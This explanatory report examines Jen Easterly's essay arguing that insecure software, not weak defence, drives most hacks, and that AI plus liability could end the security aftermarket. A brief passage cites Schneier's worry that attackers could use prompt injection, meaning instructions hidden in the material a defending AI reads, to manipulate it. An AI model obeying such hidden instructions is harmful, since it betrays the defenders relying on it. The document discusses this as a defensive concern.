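# Jen Easterly's essay "The End of Cybersecurity" and its case that AI can fix insecure software

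## The essay and its diagnosis: insecure software

In mid-October 2025, the journal *Foreign Affairs* published *The End of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. Easterly argues that most hacks succeed because software makers ship products with well-known, preventable defects, and that the cybersecurity industry exists largely to make up for those defects. She thinks the country could do without that industry in its present form if makers had good reason to build secure software and used artificial intelligence to repair the code already in use.

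Easterly had made the argument publicly shortly before the essay appeared, at an event run by the legal website Lawfare. Friedman (2025) covered the event in *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*. In the essay, she sums up the argument by saying that what Americans call a cybersecurity problem is really "a software quality problem".

Easterly is a former army officer who helped create US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and later ran resilience at the bank Morgan Stanley. From 2021 to January 2025 she directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and water systems defend themselves. CISA has little power to compel anyone, and in a 2025 interview with Just Security she described it as a voluntary agency, neither a regulator nor a police force.

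Her main effort to change how companies make software was therefore a campaign of persuasion called Secure by Design. Its principle is that makers build security into a product from the start, so that customers need not add it. Ten agencies, including CISA, signed a founding paper in 2023, and CISA summed up the paper's message as a need to "bake security into product development". In a speech at Carnegie Mellon University the same year, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, Easterly gave the campaign three principles: the burden of safety should never fall solely on the customer, makers should be radically open about the safety problems in their products, and their leaders should publish plans for building safer ones. CISA then invited vendors to sign a pledge to take concrete steps. By her account, hundreds signed voluntarily.

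Easterly hopes to see the security industry end in its present form. Since January 2026 she has been chief executive of RSAC, the company that runs the industry's main conference. RSAC expected more than 40,000 visitors and over 650 exhibitors at the March 2026 event.

### Vulnerabilities and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner does not want. A patch is a change to existing software that removes a flaw, and users must install it. A flaw in Cisco network switches, which attackers used in two of the hacking campaigns Easterly cites, shows how vulnerabilities and patches relate.

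The switches had a feature called Smart Install, which let a central device set up new switches remotely. On affected versions, the feature was on by default and accepted messages from the network. Each message contained some data and its length. The switch copied the data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. Without a password, an attacker could send too much data, overwrite the neighbouring memory and run code of their choice on the switch. This mistake is called a buffer overflow, and a simple length check would have prevented it.

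Cisco released a patch on 28 March 2018. According to CERT-EU's *Cisco Smart Install Protocol Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018), attacks were under way within two weeks, and about 168,000 vulnerable devices were still open to the Internet. The patch left the work to customers, who had to find out whether Smart Install was running and which software version each switch had, and then upgrade it. Those who could not upgrade could turn Smart Install off, though some users found that it might come back on after a restart. In August 2025, the FBI warned that Russian intelligence hackers were using the same flaw against old, unpatched Cisco devices.

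This is why Easterly does not see patching as a sign of health. At Carnegie Mellon, ITPro reported, she attacked the industry's tolerance of "Patch Tuesday", the day each month when Microsoft and others release fixes. *Patching is Not Security* (2014), a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, had already made this point. It argued that the failure is whatever made the patch necessary, and that the remedy is to build products that don't need one. For Smart Install, that would have meant checking the length before copying, and leaving the feature off until a customer asked for it.

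### The intrusions she cites

Easterly begins her history with the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988 and which accidentally crippled much of the early Internet. The worm got into machines through a buffer overflow in a common network program and through a debugging feature in a mail program that let strangers run commands. It also guessed weak passwords. Easterly writes that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, hacking groups tied to China's Ministry of State Security and its army, have exploited the same types of flaw since at least 2021.

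Salt Typhoon breaks into telecommunications companies' routers to spy. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies in thirteen countries, including the US, describes the group's methods and supports most of what Easterly claims about it. The agencies date the activity to at least 2021 and link it to Chinese companies that supply both the ministry and the army. The hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch for it. The agencies list the Smart Install overflow among the flaws to fix first. Most of the others on that list let an intruder skip the login or inject commands into a device, which is closer to the worm's route through the mail program than to its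 buffer overflow, so "the same types" holds if read loosely. The agencies add that how the hackers first got in remains "a critical information gap", and their findings cover only the break-ins that someone has reconstructed.

Volt Typhoon worried Easterly more. US agencies judge that its hackers are positioning themselves inside American infrastructure to disrupt it in a crisis, apparently not to gather information. Easterly has in mind a crisis over Taiwan that turns into conflict. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, issued in February 2024 while she led the agency, confirms break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some dating back at least five years. In one case the hackers probably entered through an unpatched firewall, whose logs showed traces of a buffer overflow.

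The same advisory only partly supports her account of the hackers' methods. In The Long Game's May 2026 podcast interview, *America’s Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, she said these hackers "were not using exotic cyber weapons" and were just taking advantage of basic defects in routers, switches and firewalls. CISA and its partners report that the group often uses published attack code for known flaws, but they also call it adept at finding and exploiting zero-days. Once inside, the hackers rarely used malicious software. They stole valid passwords and used the administrative tools already on the victim's machines. Better-made firewalls would do less against that stage than against the break-in.

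In her third example, Easterly writes that hackers from Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) exploited an unpatched flaw in 2025 to compromise thousands of routers and switches connected to US infrastructure. The FBI confirms the scale, reporting that the hackers collected configuration files from thousands of devices and changed the files on only some of them to give themselves access. But besides exploiting that flaw, which was in Smart Install, the hackers also abused SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment remotely. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory published nine months after the essay, reverses her emphasis. It reports that the FSB unit mainly scans for devices that accept common or default SNMP passwords and only occasionally exploits software flaws.

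Whether that counts against her depends on how broadly one defines software quality. The customer is at fault for leaving a default password unchanged, but the maker chose to ship a product that works with one. CISA's founding paper of 2023 had "Security-by-Design and Default" in its title, and Easterly has long treated unsafe settings as a design failure. Her favourite example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to figures ITPro reported, 95% of Apple's iCloud users had it, compared with 3% of Twitter's users. If software quality includes default settings, the Russian campaign still fits her diagnosis. But she presents it as a case of hackers exploiting an unpatched flaw, and it is the weakest of her three examples of that.

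All three are also state campaigns against infrastructure, so they cannot by themselves support her statement about "most intrusions". Critics dispute that statement, arguing that many breaches begin without any software flaw.

### Why vendors keep shipping flaws

Easterly argues that vendors still make such mistakes, which they have known how to avoid since 1988, mainly for economic reasons. Most buyers have no practical way to judge whether a program is secure and must take the vendor's word. Vendors therefore compete on what buyers can see, such as a lower price, an earlier release, or easy connections to other systems, some of which make the product less safe.

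On The Long Game, Easterly called software a credence good, the economists' term for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after they buy it. Car repair is a common example. By contrast, a shopper can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. With software, a company that gets through a year without a breach does not know whether its software was secure or whether nobody attacked it, and a company that is breached may never learn whether the product or its own settings were at fault.

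Suppose two vendors sell billing software to clinics, and each spends $100 a year per customer on everything except security. Vendor A spends nothing on security and charges $110. Vendor B spends another $15 on careful design and testing and charges $125. A breach costs a clinic $1,000. The yearly chance of a breach is 4% with A's product and 1% with B's, so the expected losses are $40 and $10 a year. A third firm sells a monitoring service for $12 that catches intruders sooner and halves the damage from a breach of A's product.

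| What the clinic buys | Price per year | Expected breach loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's software alone | $110 | $40 | $150 |
| A's software plus monitoring | $122 | $20 | $142 |
| B's software | $125 | $10 | $135 |

B's product is the best buy, but the clinic sees only the prices and both vendors' claims that their software is secure. It picks A's product, and B either loses the sale or stops spending the $15. The clinic is then right to add monitoring, which saves it $8. The monitoring firm does honest work, but the clinic still ends up $7 worse off than it would have been with B's product.

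That third firm stands for what Easterly calls the cybersecurity aftermarket: the antivirus programs, firewalls, detection systems and other products that protect customers from flaws in software they have already bought. She praises the people who work in it and calls their interventions "rearguard actions". She could have pressed harder the point that security products are also software, and that their buyers are no better able to judge them than buyers of other software. According to the official advisories, Volt Typhoon probably entered through a firewall in the reconstructed case, and one of the flaws that Salt Typhoon exploited was in the firewalls of another security company, Palo Alto Networks.

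The example also shows why she puts so much weight on liability, a maker's legal responsibility for the harm its insecure product causes. If A and B had to pay for their customers' breaches, A's yearly cost per customer would rise to $140 and B's to $125. With the same $10 margin, A would have to charge $150 and B $135. The clinic could then choose the more secure product by price alone, without knowing anything about security. This works only if prevention costs less than the harm it prevents. If B's extra work cost $35 instead of $15, it would cost more than the $30 of losses it avoids, and even a fully liable vendor would skip it.

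In practice, customers bear the losses from insecure software. Easterly writes that the United States has no enforceable minimum standard for software security and no penalties for falling short, which makes unsafe design "a rational business choice". She invited business listeners of The Long Game to check their own software agreements, where she expected them to find a clause putting the entire risk of the purchase on the buyer. She contrasts this with cars and medical devices, whose makers are held responsible for bad products. *The Case for Digital Environmentalism*, from Georgetown University's CSET, also argues that Congress, the courts or regulators should end software vendors' ability to disclaim all liability and hold them to the standards of every other industry. The Biden administration called for software liability in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. In February 2025, *The MAGA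 Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) said that one would normally assume the idea was dead.

Little of this diagnosis was new in 2025. In a 2021 essay that he reposted as *What Will It Take?* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that cybersecurity would not improve until the economic incentives changed. He added that those incentives will not change until the political ones do, which requires voters to demand change and believe that a better alternative exists. Easterly's record at CISA fits his warning, since her agency could ask vendors to sign a pledge but could not make an insecure product more expensive to sell.

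Incentives are only part of Easterly's explanation. Much of the software that runs critical infrastructure is legacy code, some of it decades old, which is often costly and risky to change. Liability for new products would not fix the code already installed in a water plant, and Easterly concedes that rewriting such code securely was too slow and expensive to make business sense for vendors. She thinks AI has begun to change that calculation, which separates her essay from the earlier complaints.

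## How the essay says AI and new incentives could end the industry

Easterly writes that AI is becoming able to repair insecure software "across entire digital ecosystems", which she thinks could end cybersecurity "as we currently know it". She asks government agencies, large companies and investors to change vendors' incentives at the same time. OODA Loop's *Former CISA Director Jen Easterly on Securing Software at Scale* says she sees AI as the only realistic path to resilience, but leaves out the incentives. Her argument depends on both AI and incentives, because cheaper repairs do little good if vendors have no reason to make them.

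### What she expects AI to do

Easterly wants AI to write safer new code, to find and fix flaws in existing code, and to rewrite legacy code. She named all three uses in a March interview, The Register's *Jen Easterly, cybersecurity's 'relentless optimist'* (2026). In other talks she added that AI will help defenders spot attacks early and automate their responses. The aftermarket already sells products that do both, and only better code would reduce the need for them.

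Her hope for new code is plausible partly because programmers keep making the same mistakes. Enterprise Security Tech's *The end of cybersecurity as we know it*, which covers a talk she gave in San Diego, points out that many of the flaws attackers exploit belong to categories that specialists catalogued nearly two decades ago. One is SQL injection. Suppose a clinic's website looks up a patient by building a database command that includes whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database return every record. The fix is to send the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. A coding model that always wrote the lookup this way would prevent the mistake before the product shipped, so no customer would have to install a patch.

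But a vendor that competes on features and speed can use the time AI saves to ship more features. Easterly sees this danger. MSP Success' *Former CISA Director urges cyber pros to take the lead on AI* reports that in a December 2025 speech to an identity and access management conference, she asked whether the industry would finally put security first as it builds AI.

Easterly argued on The Long Game that because models are very good at writing code, they are also very good at recognising flawed code. For the Cisco switches, a model would trace data from the network into memory and find the missing length check. It could then confirm the flaw by sending an oversized message to a test switch, and propose a fix.

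The rest of the work is remediation, which includes testing the fix and installing it on every affected system. Easterly said finding flaws is much easier than fixing them. A product already in customers' hands still needs a patch, and Russian hackers were using the Smart Install flaw seven years after Cisco had released one. Finding flaws faster should help most with products that have not yet shipped, and with online services that the vendor runs itself and can repair without waiting for customers.

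When she said this in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had just released models that were unusually good at the task. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had followed with a restricted release of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Easterly had not used either model, but called them a step change based on conversations with people who had.

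### Why legacy code matters most to her

Easterly is most excited about using AI to rewrite legacy code, according to MSP Success. A month before that speech, she told a futures industry conference that this might be AI's biggest effect on security, as FIA's *Easterly* (2025) reported. Programmers call this kind of work refactoring, which means improving existing code without changing what it does.

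She gives it this weight because patching has not made the old code in critical infrastructure sound. In December she described that code as "patched and patched into a big rickety mess". A patch usually removes one flaw, while a rewrite can remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found yet. Much old code is in languages such as C, which let a program write past the end of a block of memory. Newer languages such as Rust normally prevent this. If Cisco had written Smart Install in such a language, an oversized message might have crashed the switch, but the attacker could not have used the overflow to run code on it.

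Owners have had good reason to leave old code alone, because other equipment often depends on behaviour that nobody wrote down. A pump controller might work only because an old routine is slow, and a faster replacement could make the pump fail. To reduce the risk, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. AI could do much of the work by reading the old code, translating it and writing the tests, but the comparison would still cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

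Refactoring is also limited because, by definition, it preserves what the code does, including any bad decisions. A faithful translation of Smart Install would still have been on by default and accepted messages without a password. A safer language would also do little about most of the flaws that US agencies listed for Salt Typhoon, which let an intruder skip a login or inject commands. A person or a model would have to identify each of these behaviours as a mistake and change it.

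### What has to change besides the technology

Suppose a company sells control software to water plants, and the software contains a million lines of old code. Rewriting it by hand costs $30 a line, or $30 million. With AI, it costs $5 a line, or $5 million. Either way, the rewrite would save the water plants $12 million in losses from breaches. The plants cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so the company cannot charge more for the new version. The table shows the company's gain or loss from the rewrite.

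| Who pays for breaches | Rewrite by hand | Rewrite with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The water plants | −$30 million | −$5 million |
| The software company | −$18 million | +$7 million |

The company rewrites the code only if AI makes the work cheap and the company also has to pay for breaches. If it had AI but no liability, it would be spending $5 million on a rewrite for other people's benefit. Without AI, the rewrite would require $30 million of programmers' work, so a liable company would rather pay $12 million in damages. This is the best argument for Easterly's combination of AI and new incentives, and it is also why liability might achieve more now than it would have ten years ago.

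The liability she has in mind is milder than the one in the table. On The Long Game she described a regime with "an articulable standard of care" and protection, known as a safe harbour, for vendors that use secure development practices. A court would not hold a vendor liable for a flaw if the vendor had taken the precautions that a careful maker takes. This would spare responsible companies from ruin over a single mistake, but the incentive would be only as strong as the standard. If the standard covered only newly written code, the water company could leave its million lines as they were.

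The federal government has not moved far in this direction. In May 2026 Easterly said of software liability that the country had "never done that". In autumn 2025 a writer in Lawfare who also favours liability argued that the administration could take smaller steps without waiting for Congress. That November the Federal Communications Commission moved the other way, as *Cyber Conundrum* (2026) recounts, by rescinding a Biden-era rule that sought to set minimum cybersecurity requirements for telecom companies after Salt Typhoon. The rule was aimed at phone companies rather than the makers of their routers, but a phone company with a legal duty to be secure has a reason to demand more from its equipment suppliers.

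Easterly also wants big customers to use their buying power to demand secure software, which needs no new law. At CISA she called this "secure by demand", the counterpart of Secure by Design. Her example on The Long Game was a 2025 open letter from JPMorgan's head of information security, which asked software suppliers to put secure design ahead of releasing features quickly.

By her own account, most buyers cannot judge what they are buying, which limits how far this can go. A large bank can partly get around the problem by paying experts to test products and by writing terms into contracts that are easy to check, such as a deadline for fixing a reported flaw. A small clinic can do neither, and benefits only when it happens to buy the same product as the bank. Even the bank can switch suppliers only if a better one exists. For now, buyers and suppliers negotiate these demands privately.

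Neither liability nor buying power works well for open-source software, which anyone may use and many companies build into their own products, because its developers are often volunteers who have sold nothing. Easterly therefore wants the government to pay attention to it and AI companies to fund work to make insecure open-source components safer. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly proposes that a coalition of private companies, ideally with the executive branch as its catalyst, help secure open-source software, small businesses and old industrial control systems.

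Her last demand is for consistent federal rules, and she has mostly talked about rules for AI. According to FIA, she urged the government to replace a patchwork of requirements with a single approach that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 do. As a warning, she described a 2022 clash between CISA and the Securities and Exchange Commission over competing rules on how companies must report cyber incidents. She called the result "regulatory chaos" and said it had pushed companies into ticking boxes. Consistent rules would let security staff spend less time on paperwork, but they would not by themselves give vendors a reason to write better code.

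Easterly wants the rules to bind AI companies. She told the same audience that self-policing was not enough, because private companies answer to investors. Six months later the controls were still largely voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting the release of their new models, and AI companies were letting government testers in the United States and Britain examine their models. President Trump was preparing an executive order, which Easterly expected would make some of these practices official policy.

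She praised the two companies for their restraint, although it doesn't fit well with her account of an industry that rushes products to market because nothing stops it. She knew that some people suspected the decision was a marketing exercise, but after talking to technical staff she concluded that it was responsible. She also welcomed the executive order, which suggests that she did not want to depend on companies making the same choice every time.

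### What would end

Easterly claims less than her title suggests. She writes that cyberspace "will never be completely safe", and that the cybersecurity market as it exists now need not be permanent. Attacks would continue and some companies would still sell defences, but customers might no longer routinely buy one set of products to make up for the defects in another.

The clinic from the earlier example shows how that could happen. With vendor A's insecure software, the $12 monitoring service saved the clinic $20 a year. With vendor B's software, the expected loss from breaches is only $10, so a service that halves the damage saves $5 and is no longer worth buying. The monitoring firm loses its customers as they move to better software.

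Easterly has described this outcome differently to different audiences. Friedman reported that at the Lawfare event in the autumn of 2025, Easterly spoke of ending cybersecurity as it exists today, the same limited claim as in the essay. Later in October she gave the San Diego talk at a conference held by AuditBoard, a company that sells compliance software. There she dropped the qualifier but added a large condition, saying that if people could build, deploy and govern AI securely, "I believe it will lead to the end of cybersecurity". Enterprise Security Tech took her to mean that breaches would become rare exceptions instead of a normal part of doing business. AuditBoard's *10 key takeaways from Audit & Beyond 2025* (2025) does not mention the end of cybersecurity and reports a call for vigilance and resilience.

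The strongest version of the claim about the industry appeared in November, in the abstract for a seminar Easterly gave at Oxford, which presented the opportunity as making the "cybersecurity aftermarket obsolete". In December she told the identity conference that AI would not end cybersecurity threats, but that it could make ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, "a shocking anomaly". She used the phrase again in a March 2026 interview, in which The Register reported her as saying that none of this meant the end of the nearly $250 billion cybersecurity industry as we know it.

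That is almost the reverse of the essay's wording. It is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is limited evidence of her view, but by then Easterly was also running RSAC, whose exhibitors come from the cybersecurity industry. Her new job may explain part of the change, but she had already softened the claim somewhat in the December speech. She said then that security professionals would turn to harder problems once they no longer had to compensate for badly designed software. She also told that audience that identity, which means establishing who or what is asking for access, was "the security problem". Much of that work would remain even if code improved.

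Easterly has consistently held that attacks will continue but that better software can make successful ones much rarer. She has taken two positions on the industry, however. Security companies could survive by doing different work, which would fit the essay's limited claim. But if the aftermarket's products become obsolete, the industry as we know it will have ended, whatever its employees do next.

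### Her timetable

On The Long Game in May 2026, Easterly said she believed software quality would improve significantly and cyber risk would fall significantly within two to three years, or by May 2029 at the latest. She hoped ransomware would have "plummeted" by then, but gave no figure that would count as success. Her estimate of ransomware's current size is also doubtful. She calls it a multitrillion-dollar business, but in San Diego she gave a similar size for all cybercrime, saying it would rank just behind the United States and China if it were a country.

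She also expected serious disruption along the way. She said models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within nine months to a year, and that adversaries would have them within a year. The nine-month mark is February 2027. Adversaries might develop their own models, obtain leaked ones, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers.

She had already warned in the essay that the window for using AI was closing as adversaries looked to use it too, and in November she had told the FIA audience that "there will be mass disruption". The timing is a problem for her plan, because if adversaries get these models by May 2027 and the improvement she expects takes until 2028 or 2029, attackers will have one to two years to search unrepaired software. Legacy code is likely to be the most exposed, because its owners have to test every change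 against equipment that they cannot easily switch off.

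## How commentators answered

Most of those who answered Easterly by name were responding to an April 2026 article in which she applied the essay's argument to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Bruce Schneier, the economist Robin Hanson and three security leaders at RSAC's 2026 conference discussed the same question without mentioning her, so her side of those disputes comes from her other statements.

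### Her article on Project Glasswing

The article repeats the essay's diagnosis and then discusses the flaws Anthropic's model was finding. Easterly wrote that these were "the same categories of flaws we have seen for decades". She thought the cost of dealing with them had changed, because AI could help trace the cause of a flaw, draft patches, decide which flaws to fix first, and speed up testing and installation.

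Easterly wanted to go beyond repairs. In *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, Paranj quotes her as saying that the long-term goal must be to "move security to the point of creation" by helping developers write safer software from the start. She called the moment the beginning of the end of cybersecurity as we know it, but said that its mission would continue.

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, welcomed the article. Its author took Easterly to mean that defences built on guarding the edge of a network, patching at human speed and reacting to break-ins could not survive in their present form. He saw the article as a natural extension of Secure by Design, but with the urgency now "measured in weeks, not years".

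### Sympathetic readings

Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who had worked with Easterly in the Biden administration, gave their reactions on The Long Game after interviewing her in May 2026. Sullivan said the conversation left him a little more optimistic because she had persuaded him that AI might do more to solve the problem than to worsen it. Finer found her "way less apocalyptic" than the commentary he had been reading.

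Most American infrastructure is privately owned, and the government can coax and pressure its owners but rarely compel them. Finer also worried that this put the United States at a disadvantage against authoritarian states, which supports Easterly's case for new incentives more than her hopes for AI. His worry carries more weight than the two men's approval because both are her friends and former colleagues.

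In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier describes what success might look like. AI agents in a self-healing network would continuously scan the software in use and patch each flaw they find. When one agent found a flaw, everyone running the same software would soon have the fix. Defenders would gain over time because a patched flaw is gone for good.

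Schneier calls this the truly optimistic future, but says models would have to write reliable patches as well as find flaws, and he is less confident about the patches. Customers would have to install them quickly, perhaps after an AI had tested each one on a simulated copy of their systems. Software licences would also have to change, because vendors now decide when a patch appears. If a water plant's AI agent rewrote part of the control software and a pump then failed, neither the plant nor the vendor would know who was responsible, a problem Schneier leaves to policymakers.

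Schneier also describes a second-best future for legacy code that AI can search for flaws but cannot reliably patch. An AI would inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reached the flawed program. This could protect the water plant well. But it would also be another aftermarket product, so the industry Easterly wants to end would still have a market if legacy code proves as hard to patch as Schneier fears.

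He worries most that attackers could manipulate the defending AI itself, for instance through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material it reads. He is not sure anyone will ever solve this. Easterly told Sullivan and Finer that one of CISA's last projects under her was to press the leading AI companies to build security into their models. That demand fits her principles, but companies cannot fully meet it because nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection.

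### A faster aftermarket

Bala Paranj, who writes about cloud security, accepts Easterly's diagnosis and her goal but argues that Glasswing serves neither, because all the work it speeds up takes place after someone has written and shipped the flaw. Easterly's own essay in Foreign Affairs supports his point, since she wrote that the security industry's products "fix flaws that should never have existed", which is a fair description of Glasswing. According to Resilient Cyber, JPMorgan's analysts expected the programme's main beneficiaries to be two companies that sell such products, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

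Paranj proposes that people write rules that software must satisfy, and that a machine check every change against them before it ships. For the clinic's patient lookup, a rule could forbid any database command that includes text typed by a visitor. The check would reject any such command, so the SQL injection flaw would never reach the website. Paranj compares this to a flight computer that keeps the pilot from entering a dangerous manoeuvre, and Glasswing to an inspection after the plane has landed. The check also gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model can miss a flaw or report one that does not exist, so a person has to check its findings.

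Paranj oversells the approach when he says that prevention takes no time and costs nothing to remediate. The programmer still has to rewrite the rejected change, and someone has to write and maintain the rules, which Paranj himself says most organisations do badly. Rules also do much less for code that already exists. If the water company ran a rule against buffer overflows on its million lines of C, it would get a long list of violations that it still had to fix. Easterly's answer is to have AI translate such code into a safer language whose built-in checks enforce the rule, which is the kind of prevention Paranj favours.

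Paranj also reads Easterly uncharitably. He reduces her article to the claim that Anthropic's model will solve cybersecurity, although he quotes her statement that the mission will continue. His own proposal is close enough to hers that she could adopt it without changing her argument. In it, an AI finds a new kind of flaw and a person turns the finding into a rule. Checking against that rule then keeps that kind of flaw out, so the AI has less to find each time.

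The vendor would still decide whether to switch the checks on. The liability that Easterly favours would help, because a court could ask whether the vendor had run them.

### Stolen passwords and unsafe settings

Paranj argues that many break-ins need no flaw in a program's code. Paranj separates code from settings, and applications from the cloud infrastructure they run on, which gives four places where things can go wrong. Glasswing looks for flaws in only one of them, the code of applications.

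He describes a typical break-in that exploits several weaknesses. An account has more access than it needs, a login service has a careless setting, and a flaw in the application lets the intruder take over another user's session. Glasswing might find the flaw and help fix it, but the account and the login service would remain as they were when the next flaw appeared. Some unsafe settings are not in any file that a model could read. If an engineer opens a network port from a web console during an emergency and forgets to close it, the company's files will still show the port as closed.

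Paranj's real example is a British law firm that the data protection regulator fined £60,000 after a ransomware attack. The firm had no firewall or multi-factor authentication, and an account that had been unused for years still worked. Paranj says that scanning source code would have found none of the causes. The case supports him on three of the four causes he lists, but the fourth is unpatched systems, which have known flaws in their code.

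Officials have made a similar argument without directing it at Easterly. In *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, Geller (2026) reported in September that government and industry leaders still considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. In *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Starks (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in a speech that same week that AI had exposed long-standing problems rather than created new ones. Easterly had written much the same about Glasswing, but she concluded that vendors should make better software, while Cairncross stressed basic precautions.

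Guido Grillenmeier, a technologist at the identity security company Semperis, mentions Easterly in Cyber Daily's *Cutting edge* (2026) and shares her hope that AI will find the hidden flaws in widely used software. But he would start with identity, because attackers who defeat a system's login checks "can rule the complete system". Good control over accounts limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. His employer sells that kind of control, but the advice is sensible for customers who cannot rewrite their vendors' code.

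Easterly would agree that identity matters a great deal, since she has called it "the security problem". That remark fits poorly with her claim that the country has a software quality problem. She can partly reconcile the two by treating unsafe settings as a design failure, as she does with multi-factor authentication. For example, a storage service could require a second person's approval before making patient records public.

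No vendor can know that a clinic's bookkeeper left last year and that someone should have closed the account. Better products can remind the clinic about unused accounts or lock them, which makes break-ins through them rarer. The remaining risk depends on how the clinic is run, so "software quality" describes it poorly.

### Whether attackers gain first

Commentators who raise the most common objection accept that AI may eventually make software safer, but worry about what happens before then. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe*, Hanson argues that insecure software has survived so far because finding and using its holes took people a lot of work, and that AI removes this protection. AI can also write patches, but Hanson says security experts have told him that holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and use than to patch. An attacker needs only one working hole, while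 defenders have to write a fix that breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine.

Like Easterly, Hanson expects software firms to respond by rewriting their products with AI's help. He thinks this will be slow, partly because models have little secure software to learn from. In the meantime, perhaps for a few years, most software could be easy to hack, and firms would withdraw products or remove features to protect themselves. He relies on unnamed experts for the crucial step, so his forecast depends on their judgement. In his forecast, firms would have an incentive to improve security without any new law, because customers wary of being hacked would stop buying insecure products, though only after the damage had begun.

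At RSAC's conference in March 2026, two months after Easterly became its chief executive, three security leaders gave a similar warning: Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant; Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies; and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. Otto (2026) reports in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that they expected two to three years of upheaval. Mandia called it "a perfect storm for offense". He said that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that AI lets that attacker move faster.

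Stamos said AI developers already knew of thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. AI was then still much better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks that get past the protections in modern processors, but he thought that might change within six months to a year. Mandia and Stamos both work for companies that sell security products, so they gain if customers are alarmed. But they spoke before Anthropic announced its model, which makes their warning look better timed than many.

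Stamos went further than Easterly on legacy code. He said each new generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software, until the only answer was to rebuild the foundations, "and nobody is doing that". By June Easterly had proposed a billion-dollar public-interest fund for open-source security. Alan Shimel, a columnist for Security Boulevard, called the need undeniable but titled his response "Let's Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars". He worried about the growing number of separate efforts, and argued that money would not help much if several groups repaired one popular component and nobody touched the next.

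Shimel's April column, "The Treatment Was Successful. Unfortunately the Patient Died", had already described the wider dispute as a choice between "Cyber Nirvana" and the "Vulnpocalypse". In Shimel and Ashley's podcast episode *The Cyber Core Collapse*, the cloud security specialist Rich Mogull made the pessimistic case. He urged defenders to stop relying on scanning and patching and to limit what an intruder can reach, by dividing networks into sealed sections and checking every access request. Yet in Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is Here*, he agreed with Anthropic that AI will eventually favour defenders, because fixing flaws scales better than exploiting them. He also warned that fixing the code is not the same as fixing the problem, and that Glasswing only gives defenders more time.

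Easterly grants that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. She answered on The Long Game that restricting a model's release gives defenders a head start. She thought the United States would have been in a very bad position if China had built such a model first.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly customers install patches. Suppose 1,000 water plants use a product with a hidden flaw, and in a year attackers will have a model that can find it. With early access to the model, the vendor finds the flaw and releases a patch after three months. If 10% of the remaining unpatched plants install it each month, 387 will still be exposed when attackers get the model, compared with 75 if the rate is 25%. All 1,000 would be exposed without the head start, so Easterly is right that it helps, but her critics are right that slow installation can waste much of it.

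A patch can also help attackers, who can study it to learn where the flaw was. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its model turned known flaws into eight different working attacks within hours, for well under $20,000. A plant that waits to install the patch is then worse off than before the vendor released it.

Sullivan asked Easterly whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage over the next two to three years. She said both sides keep getting better, then talked about Volt Typhoon and her long-term optimism. She had already predicted significant disruption along the way, so she and the pessimists may disagree less about those years than about what follows them.

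### When attackers change their methods

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who twice worked on cyber issues in the White House, quotes Easterly and takes a longer view than her other critics. He divides attacks into those that exploit flaws and those that deceive people or systems, and argues that the balance between the two has shifted before.

In January 2003, Healey was working at an investment bank when a worm called SQL Slammer spread across the Internet. It reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes without having to trick anyone, because so many computers had the same flaw. The bank disconnected from the Internet for a week while it patched its systems. By the best estimates Healey could find, worms of this kind caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

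Pressure from customers and policymakers had led Microsoft to start changing how it made software before Slammer struck. In early 2002 it stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees worked on security. Over the following years, widespread flaws became less common, and worms gave way to attacks by professional criminals and spies, who relied more on deception.

Microsoft is a strong precedent for Easterly's case. Under pressure, the dominant vendor put security ahead of features and made a whole kind of attack rarer. However, Healey gives part of the credit to the security industry, which was adding new layers of defence in the same years. Safer software did not put that industry out of business either, and it grew as attackers found other ways in.

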